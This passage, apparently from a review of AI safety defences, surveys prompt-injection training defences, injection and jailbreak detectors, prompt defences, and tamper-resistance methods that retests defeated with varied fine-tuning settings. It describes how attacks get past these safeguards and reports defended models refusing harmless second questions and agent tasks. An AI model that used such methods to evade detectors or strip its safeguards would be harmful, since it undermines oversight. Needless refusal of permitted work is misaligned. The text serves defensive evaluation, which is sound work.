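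### Attacks with more varied tasks

Jia and colleagues also replaced the single injected phrase with a task from their collections, which they put into the data of another task. For example, the text given to a model for grammar correction might contain a spam-detection task. They scored how well the model did the injected task. When the attack combined known hand-written tricks, the undefended Instruct model scored 0.52 on the language tasks, the StruQ version 0.03 and the SecAlign version 0.06. Both defences still worked against such attacks, though slightly less well than against the original phrase.

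On MMLU, the same attack scored 0.10 against StruQ and 0.14 against SecAlign, but these scores may not reflect any successful injections. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the correct letter for the injected question, and the researchers chose pairs of questions whose correct letters differed. A model that ignores the injection and answers the original question wrongly will still give the injected question's letter about a third of the time. A model that is wrong on 66% of questions would therefore score about 0.22 without following any injections, if it always answered.

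The automated attack gave much worse results. GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two collections, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. In the original test on the same Instruct model, with the single phrase, it had succeeded in 4% of cases against StruQ and in none against SecAlign. Jia and colleagues ran GCG on only 50 language-task cases and 25 MMLU cases because it takes so much computing time, but differences of this size are far too large to be chance. (Attacks adapted to these defences do better still.)

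### Skipping the second question

Lower scores don't show what a model has learned to do wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns a simpler rule that fits its training examples as well as the intended one. In SecAlign's training examples, the injected instruction is always in the data and always the last instruction in the input. A model that ignores instructions in the data and a model that ignores the last instruction would behave the same throughout training, but differently when a legitimate instruction comes last.

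Li and colleagues tested this by putting two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt and asking for both answers. They counted a refusal whenever they could find no answer to a question in the output, so their "refusals" include blank and garbled responses. These are the results for MMLU questions:

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
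|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 55% | 29.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62% | 30% | 19% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 90% | 31% | 4% |

The StruQ version of Llama 3 answered only a tenth of the second questions but got about half of those right, so most of its lost marks came from questions it didn't answer. The four defended models refused between 34% and 74% of second questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They refused less often on 30 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, but every model, including the undefended ones, got all of those problems wrong.

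The undefended models refused at most 4% of the MMLU questions, but according to the paper's appendix, those figures come from prompts with a single question, so they don't show how an undefended model handles two. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared undefended and StruQ versions of Mistral on 173 prompts with five harmless questions each. The undefended model kept answering to the end, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

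In the Llama 3 prompts, a system message asked for answers to both questions, with the first in the user's slot and the second in a separate slot for input data. StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to disregard instructions in the data, which is some reason to count refusing the second question as intended behaviour. But the trusted system message had asked the model to answer that question, which made it material to work on. SecAlign models can sometimes distinguish such material from instructions they should ignore. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3 to reword commands supplied as data, the SecAlign version treated the command as text to reword in 52% of the 50 cases they checked by hand, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

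The layout of the Llama 3 prompts may also have caused some of the refusals. The original SecAlign format for this model has no third slot, and its developers warn that performance may drop unpredictably if the format differs from the one used in training.

In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the same instruction block, and nothing marked the second one as data. The models still refused 62% and 90% of the second questions on MMLU. These refusals are hard to defend as intended behaviour, since the same person had plainly asked both questions. They are less surprising given SecAlign's format for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which put only a space between the instruction and the data. That model had little except position to go on when identifying which instruction to ignore. The refusals may well result from the training examples, even though nobody wanted them.

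Li and colleagues ran two other tests, which are weaker evidence about StruQ and SecAlign. In one, they gave the models 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and asked whether each prompt was an injection. Undefended Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 of them, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the figures were 3, 17 and 0. These differences are small, and neither defence trains a model to do this task. The increases of 40 to 50 percentage points that Li and colleagues highlight came from separate detectors.

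The third test was meant to show that the defended models do badly on subjects missing from their training data. On Llama 3, average accuracy on the three question sets fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. On Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. The paper describes these as tests with one question per prompt, but five of the six averages match the results of the two-question test. Much of the apparent loss therefore probably comes from the models again skipping the second question.

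Accuracy on the first question in each pair is a better measure of the loss not caused by skipping. On MMLU, undefended Llama 3 got 68% of these questions right, compared with 60% after StruQ and 55% after SecAlign. Mistral fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence. Here too, the undefended models were probably given only one question at a time, so some of the gap may come from the defended models' longer prompts. The gap is still consistent with the losses that Jia and colleagues measured.

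### The developers' repair

The SecAlign paper says that every request in its utility tests contained one instruction, so the developers were unsure how the models would handle several harmless ones. They found out when they applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it as an *agent*, which uses tools such as file readers and web browsers to carry out a task. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tool-using tasks, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Its MMLU score fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%, another case of a multiple-choice test failing to detect serious damage.

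They traced much of this to the position of the injections in the training data. In one AgentDojo task, the system message gives several general instructions, and the user then asks the model to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. A version trained only with injections at the end returned an empty message. This is a better answer to the earlier objection than the two-question test, because the user's request was in a trusted slot and the model had been trained with a separate slot for untrusted data. The original SecAlign recipe also had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the model did almost nothing, so an attacker had little to hijack.

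The new recipe, Meta SecAlign, makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data instead of the end. It also replaces davinci003's training answers with answers from the model itself. Before training, the undefended model answers the real instruction without the injection, which gives the preferred answer, and then the injected instruction alone, which gives the rejected one. Training then has less reason to change the model's general style. The developers tested each change separately:

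| Version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | MMLU | AgentDojo (97 tasks) | WASP (37 web tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.3% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 85.8% | 6.2% | 45.9% |
| Model's own answers, injections at the end | 82.1% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
| davinci003's answers, varied positions | 85.9% | 15.5% | 48.6% |
| Both changes (Meta SecAlign) | 85.9% | 84.5% | 59.5% |

Either change alone left the model almost useless on AgentDojo, so the positional shortcut was only part of the problem. The old training answers also harmed the model, which fits the losses that Jia and colleagues found when SecAlign started from a model with better instruction training. When trained on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, it scored 57.7% on AgentDojo but was less well protected. On SEP, 36.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.0% when the model learned from its own answers.

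Varying the injection's position still leaves a possible shortcut. A model that obeyed only the first instruction in its input would fit all the new training examples, because even an injection at the start of the data comes after the real instruction. The AgentDojo result suggests that the 70B model didn't learn this rule, since the user's requests in that benchmark come after the system's instructions.

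The largest drop Chen and colleagues report across eight utility tests is 2.7 percentage points, on WASP. That is one task out of 37, and the 95% confidence interval for the defended model's score runs from 42% to 75%, so the true loss could be much larger. SEP provides stronger evidence, with 9,160 requests. Utility there fell from 62.1% to 60.4%, which is probably a real but small loss. The defended model was also much better at rewording commands without obeying them, getting 78.9% correct compared with 19.8% before the defence was added.

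The rise on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 84.5% probably came from fixing an unrelated fault in one model. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating the same calls. The defended model stopped doing so, but the developers don't know why. On three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, AgentDojo scores fell by one or two percentage points, so Meta SecAlign probably just preserves an agent's abilities, roughly speaking. The developers acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

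A later test by other researchers supports part of this. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of agent tasks in which the situation changes as the agent works. Under attack, Meta SecAlign completed about 80% of the AgentDojo tasks but only 53.4% of the new ones, and the attackers' success rate rose more than fourfold from 1.9%. It still completed more of the new tasks than any of the other four defences. Those four protected GPT-4o, which completed around half of the tasks on each benchmark without a defence and far fewer of the new ones with any of the four. Part of Meta SecAlign's drop may be due to harder tasks rather than the defence. Separating the two would require the undefended Llama 3.3's score on the same tasks.

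## Attack detectors and prompt defences on new data and new models

Detectors and prompt defences don't change the model's weights, so they can't erase its abilities as StruQ, SecAlign and RepBend sometimes did. A *detector* is a separate program, usually a small language model, that checks each input before the main model receives it and blocks any that look like attacks. A *prompt defence* changes the main model's input, for example by adding a warning or removing suspicious text. Both are easy to add to an existing product. But a detector that works on one collection of text may miss attacks or block harmless inputs in another, and a prompt defence that helps one model may not help a different one.

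### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the input if its score reaches a threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of attacks it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through.

Many papers instead report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every attack outscores every harmless input.

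A detector can have a perfect AUC and still be useless at its chosen threshold. Suppose harmless emails score between 0.6 and 0.7 and attacks between 0.8 and 0.9. The AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every email and a threshold of 0.95 misses every attack. A threshold of 0.75 would separate the two groups, but finding it requires labelled examples of the same kind of email.

Jia and colleagues found both kinds of failure in two released detectors. PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on examples of jailbreaks and injections. Attention Tracker measures whether a language model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, has moved from the user's instruction to an instruction in the data. The tests used hand-written injections and the same language tasks and MMLU questions as the tests of StruQ and SecAlign.

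| Detector | Test set | AUC | Clean samples flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Language tasks | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | MMLU | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Language tasks | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

PromptGuard caught every attack because it flagged nearly every input. Attention Tracker's threshold worked for the language tasks but was too strict for MMLU, where a different threshold would have caught almost all the attacks with few false alarms.

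In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then tested the same threshold on other data. One detector was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model asked whether the input contained an injection. On emails and tables with hidden instructions to change the form of the answer, such as translating it, this detector had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have helped.

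ProtectAI v2, a released classifier, flagged 40% of the same harmless documents and missed 69% of the attacks. Its AUC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't have made it a good detector for this data.

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a way to check whether a threshold will carry over between datasets. For each dataset, the tester finds the threshold that gives the target false positive rate. If these thresholds are close together, one threshold should suit all the datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the models with the highest AUC weren't always the best at low false positive rates, so AUC alone isn't enough even for comparing detectors.

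### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most of a detector's alarms can be false, because most documents it reads are harmless. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, a million documents include 1,000 injections. A detector that catches 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents would catch 950 of them and also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

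In general, if a fraction *p* of documents contain attacks, the detector catches a fraction *d* of them and it flags a fraction *f* of harmless documents, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, the original detector would look excellent, because 99% of its alarms would be real.

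In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) made a similar calculation for detectors they had trained. Their most accurate one flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. With nine harmless prompts for every attack, 89% of its alarms would be real, but with 999 for every attack, only 7% would be.

Many test sets are too small to show whether a detector's false positive rate is low enough. Even if Attention Tracker flagged none of the 700 clean language-task samples, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.5%. In the example above, that would mean about 5,000 false alarms for 1,000 attacks.

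The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. *Gate AI* limits the false-positive rate to 1% because, it reports, people start to ignore or bypass a detector when the rate is above roughly that level. An agent may have to abandon its whole task if the detector blocks one document. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless document, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

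Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. PIGuard, a released detector, flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs at its default threshold. Blocking these outputs would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs was a short message confirming a password change.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Detectors can learn shortcuts much as StruQ and SecAlign did. Words such as "override" are common in attacks, so a classifier can do well in training by flagging prompts that contain them. Li and colleagues tested five released detectors on their 113 harmless prompts with trigger words, then again with those words removed. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

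| Detector | Other harmless prompts | 113 prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The first two columns come from different collections of prompts, so the last two are a fairer comparison, although Li and colleagues emphasise the increase from the first to the second. Trigger words explain most of ProtectAI's false alarms on these prompts. They explain much less for Lakera Guard, which still flagged almost half the prompts without trigger words. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts of every kind, so trigger words were not their main problem.

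An obvious remedy is to add harmless examples with suspicious wording to the training data. Shire and Kim tried this with detectors that scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. They used 600 harmless prompts they had written themselves and 872 from public collections, all about security and related subjects.

Shire and Kim's most accurate detector initially flagged 48% of the written prompts and 31.4% of the public ones. They then retrained it with 419 extra harmless examples, similar in style to the written prompts. False alarms on the written prompts fell to 0.1%, but the detector still flagged 31.0% of the public ones. They didn't test whether extra examples from the public collections would have helped.

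Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem either. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. In one training run, the most accurate detector confidently misclassified 32% of all the harmless security prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. A typical chatbot would get fewer such prompts, but a company that offers security advice might get many.

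### Results that don't carry over between benchmarks

Even a test on prompts that a detector has never seen can be too easy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was 0.996 with the usual method, which splits every dataset between training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing.

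The classifiers could partly succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. For example, if every email in the Enron collection is harmless, a classifier can label those emails correctly by recognising their style, without being able to recognise attacks. Another classifier identified the source dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time.

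*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a larger drop. Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens prompts, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training. But the new prompts also disguised their purpose better, so part of the drop may be because they were harder to classify.

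In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a platform that runs the same defences on many datasets. They assembled 13 datasets covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. For each document, a language model wrote a suitable injected task, such as adding a phishing link, advertising a product, claiming that the user's subscription had expired or faking a system failure. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded. Geng and colleagues tested eight defences with their default settings, and also ran them on older benchmarks.

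The table shows attack success rates for six of these defences on five test sets. OPI is the collection of language tasks that Jia and colleagues used, and SEP is the one that SecAlign's developers used. SQuAD contains questions about short passages, GovReport contains long government reports, and WASP contains web pages. The SQuAD and GovReport figures are for an attack that combines several hand-written tricks. The last column gives the average utility score on the 13 datasets without an attack.

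| Defence | OPI | SEP | SQuAD | GovReport | WASP | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 97% | 89% | 37% | 0.74 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 2% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.15 |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 38% | 0.74 |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 24% | 11% | 27% | 0.63 |
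| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 60% | 89% | 37% | 0.74 |

PromptGuard and PIGuard stopped every attack on the two older benchmarks and on SQuAD, but few on GovReport. Document length is a likely reason, though Geng and colleagues didn't test it separately. An injection makes up only a small part of a long report, and some small detectors can read only 512 tokens at once. On another set of long documents, PromptGuard didn't change utility or the success rate of either the combined attack or a plain injected instruction, so it probably flagged almost none of those inputs.

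The last three defences try to remove injected text before the main model reads it. On the 13 datasets, PISanitizer cut the average success rate of the combined attack from 72% to 4% without reducing utility, but it made no difference on WASP. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find the injected text, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 6%, but only reduced the average on the 13 datasets from 72% to 58%. The AgentDojo test also used a more capable main model, GPT-4o, so the change of benchmark may not fully explain the difference.

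In Jia and colleagues' MMLU test, Attention Tracker missed most attacks but flagged no harmless inputs. In PIArena, it stopped nearly all attacks but blocked so many harmless documents that utility fell to 0.15, and to zero on several datasets.

PromptGuard's false positive rate also varied widely. It was 89% on Jia and colleagues' language tasks, 32% on AgentDojo in Liu's test and 0.6% on the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). The papers may not have used the same version or the same rule for raising an alarm. For example, the first version gives separate probabilities for injections and jailbreaks, and Liu added them together.

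Some attacks contain no instruction for a detector to find. In another PIArena test, the attacker put false information into documents that the main model used to answer questions. The attack worked 81% of the time with no defence, 81% with PIGuard and 74% with PromptGuard. Detecting such an attack would require knowing which statements were false.

### Newer detectors on agent data

Liu tested fifteen released detectors, some of which narrow the gap between published results and performance on new data. To get tool outputs that were certainly harmless, he replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, without running a language model. He then added attacks. In AgentDojo, these could appear wherever the benchmark allows an injection, and in τ-bench they were in product names, which an outside seller might write. The third test set was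 BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and coding questions with injected instructions.

For each test set, the table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught when their thresholds allowed 1% false positives on that set. The last column shows how many harmless AgentDojo outputs they flagged at their default thresholds.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
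|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 31.9% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Across all the detectors, rank on BIPIA didn't predict rank on AgentDojo. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 would mean an identical order. False positive rates carried over better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

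PIGuard did better on AgentDojo in PIArena, where it cut attack success from 42% to 15%. But PIArena used the default threshold, at which PIGuard also flags many harmless outputs. With a threshold strict enough to avoid those false alarms, it misses nearly every attack. PIArena didn't report the utility of detectors on agent benchmarks, so its result doesn't show the effect of the false alarms.

Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu added to τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Training on those short prompts gave PIGuard no advantage inside τ-bench outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the attacks that used the 53 instructions and 55.8% of the other attacks.

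The Horizon-Labs detector is the most encouraging case. Its developers trained it on text similar to the inputs agents receive, and Liu found nothing copied from any of the three benchmarks in the training sources he searched. Wolf Defender also did well, but its developers had already evaluated it on data derived from AgentDojo, so its τ-bench result is better evidence that its performance carries over to new data.

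These gains don't extend to every kind of input. Horizon-Labs missed 62% of the BIPIA attacks and Wolf Defender missed 96%, so neither would be a safe choice for screening ordinary emails without further tests. Liu also picked each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs on which he measured it, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in use. All the attacks came from fixed lists. (Attackers who adapt to a detector are a separate problem.)

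*GuardrailAgent* describes a newer detector for jailbreaks. The detector caught every attempt from two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, and flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts in its developers' test set. At that rate, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms per million documents in the base-rate example.

### Moving a prompt defence to another model

Prompt defences can also give different results when only the main model changes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* attacked seven open-weight models but tested its four defences on only two of them, with the same 20 jailbreak prompts for each. These are the attack success rates:

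| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Blocking suspicious phrases | 35% | 25% |
| Reminding the model to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Blocking unusual characters and encodings | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing seemed to work well on Llama and not at all on Mistral. With paraphrasing, successful attacks on Mistral rose from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance, but the difference between 12 successes on Mistral and one on Llama is too large to be chance. However, each model paraphrased its own prompts, so moving the defence changed both the model that rewrote the request and the model that answered it. Using the same paraphraser for both would show which change mattered.

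The Llama result is less certain because the study scored these tests with the judge that mistook refusals with curly apostrophes for successful attacks. In the main test of 250 attacks per model, at least 49 of the 102 successes it recorded against Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals. Some of the nine successes against the undefended Llama in the smaller test may also have been refusals, in which case paraphrasing prevented fewer harmful answers than the table suggests. The 49 errors don't affect Mistral, but the judge also counted many confused answers as successes.

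The reminder had the best results on both models, but the study didn't measure how often it made them refuse harmless requests. Similar wording caused such refusals in *Beyond the Prompt*. The study tested the other three defences on only ten harmless prompts, so even a defence that blocked none of them could have an actual false positive rate as high as 31%.

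## Open-weight models trained to resist retraining: TAR and RepNoise

Detectors and prompt defences can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can often undo it. RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, are meant to make this retraining fail. The RepNoise paper reported that its model withstood training on 10,000 harmful examples, and the TAR paper at first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. Other researchers then broke both defences by repeating almost the same attacks. They also found that TAR had destroyed most of the model's maths ability and much of its coding ability.

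### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

A model that has learned to refuse may still have most of what it needs for a harmful answer in its activations, so a little retraining can bring the answer back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy that information. Their training minimises

*L* = *L*_retain − *β* · *L*_harm + *α* · *L*_noise

*L*_retain is the model's prediction error on safe answers, and *L*_harm is its error on harmful ones. The minus sign before *L*_harm means that training increases that error. *L*_noise measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random numbers. If a layer's activations were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text, so later layers could not use them to build a harmful answer.

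The −*β* · *L*_harm term has no lower limit, as with the similar term in RepBend. In practice, Rosati and colleagues replaced *L*_harm with its logarithm, which grows much more slowly, so that this term would not dominate the other two.

RepNoise also applies the last two terms at every layer, because a change confined to the last few layers is easy to undo. In one test, the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 0.73 and the defended model's to 0.10. A third version, whose early layers were kept fixed during defence training, reached 0.72.

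The scores came from a classifier that rated answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The base model was Llama 2 7B Chat, and both the defence and the attacks used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The attacks fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three *learning rates*, which set the size of each change to the weights. After the attacks, the undefended model's score had risen from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13.

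Scores on ability tests fell by at most two percentage points, but most of these tests were multiple-choice, the kind that missed the damage done by RepBend. The defended model also did as well as the original on five harmless writing tasks after fine-tuning on them, which is better evidence that it kept its abilities.

Rosati and colleagues reported that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, and that the results were sensitive to the training settings. In the main tests, the attacker used the same examples as the defender. Holding back whole categories of harm from the defender made little difference, but those categories came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. The defence failed when the attacker used a different collection of harmful questions.

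### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) mainly for *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose expert knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and not to relearn it even if an attacker tried to retrain the model.

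The first stage resembles RepNoise. It pushes the activations on biology texts towards random values, while ordinary training on a retain set preserves other abilities. On its own, this stage was easy to undo. The second stage repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. The training program makes a copy of the model and attacks it by fine-tuning it for 64 steps.
2. At several points during the attack, the program measures how well the copy predicts biology text.
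3. It works out how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would predict this text less well.
4. It combines this change with one that preserves performance on the retain set, updates the original model and discards the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*_TR · E[*L*_TR(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*_retain · *L*_retain(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the kinds of attack used in training. *L*_TR is low when the attacked model predicts biology text badly. *L*_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text are similar to what they were before. For biology, *λ*_TR was 4 and *λ*_retain was 1.

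The third step would take a lot of computation to do exactly, because a change in *θ* affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift, attack(*θ*) = *θ* + *δ*. Moving *θ* slightly then moves the attacked weights by the same amount, so the program can calculate the best change at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. This ignores that an attack on different weights would take a different path.

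For *L*_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising *entropy*, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, than by maximising a version of the attacker's loss (its prediction error). When they maximised loss, it shot up for the first few steps of the attack and then stayed low. With entropy, the attacker's average loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps in one test. A loss of 7 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

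Strengthening the protection made the model less capable in other subjects. Raising *λ*_TR from 1 to 4 lowered the average post-attack score on dangerous biology from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the MMLU score on other subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%. The original model scored 67.3% on those subjects.

### The claims for TAR

The first version of the TAR paper, as Qi and colleagues quote it, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps after tests with 28 attacks. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, with up to 26 attacks that usually run for 500. Both use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. These are the revised results:

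| WMDP subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks | Best rival, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The developers also trained a version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, with much weaker results. After five attacks, HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Its MT-Bench conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1. Circuit breakers, which aren't designed to resist retraining, did worse than ordinary refusal training in this test, with a jailbreak success rate of 84.8%.

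Tamirisa and colleagues consider only fine-tuning attacks and acknowledge that some types succeed. They describe TAR as a way to make attacks harder, and accept that attackers can eventually get around it. They also warn ordinary users that fine-tuning the model on data that happens to include the restricted biology could make it perform badly.

Using an average also makes the defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who can choose which attack to use. If 26 of 28 attacks leave the model at 25% and the other two bring it back to 70%, the average is 28%, which looks close to chance, but an attacker needs only one of those two. Something similar happened with TAR. Two of the 28 original attacks used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and trains a small set of added weights, and both largely broke the defence. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28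 were variations of a single attack on the same biology dataset, which gave the two LoRA attacks even less weight in the average.

### The same attacks, run again

Qi and colleagues tested the checkpoints the developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack each defence was supposed to withstand. They used the second TAR checkpoint unless marked otherwise in the table.

| What changed | Defence | Developers' result | Result of the retest |
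|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the attacker's training data, five runs | RepNoise | Harmfulness of 0.10 to 0.13 at the two higher learning rates | Almost the same as the undefended model in the worst run |
| Order of the attacker's training data, five runs | TAR | Two attacks recovered nothing; a third raised WMDP biology to about 45% | More than 60% in the worst run of each attack |
| Training program | RepNoise | As in the first row | As harmful as the undefended model, with less variation between runs |
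| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | Not tested | Most of the biology score recovered in every run |
| Prompt format, with no retraining | TAR, first checkpoint | About 25% on WMDP biology | More than 45% |

RepNoise's code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result every time. As their first and smallest change, Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five random seeds. The developers' figures for both defences fell within the range of the new results, so they were accurate for the runs the developers reported. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the most harmful model.

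For the second test, they replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. This made the attacks on both defences more reliable. A fault in RepNoise's original attack code may have contributed to the difference. The code trained the model to predict not only the harmful answer but also the question and the blank padding that brings short examples up to a standard length. Training on padding can weaken an attack and make a defence look stronger than it is.

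The third change, to the attack on TAR, altered only how the learning rate rose and fell. The attack sometimes failed with one of the developers' schedules but succeeded consistently with the new one. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. Under the original schedules, the first few updates were so large that the loss jumped, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this damaged the model too badly for the attack to recover. The new schedule mostly prevented the jump, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero.

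TAR may therefore work largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. The developers had chosen entropy over prediction error to avoid a similar problem. Their version kept the loss high throughout the 64 simulated steps, but the simulations didn't include every schedule an attacker might use.

The fourth test involved no retraining. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's normal chat format. The first TAR checkpoint then tended to write a full answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option it had chosen. The checkpoint scored above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human readers judged its answers. The second checkpoint, whose retain set no longer included the biology texts left in by mistake, stayed near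 chance in both formats.

### Side effects that the original tests missed

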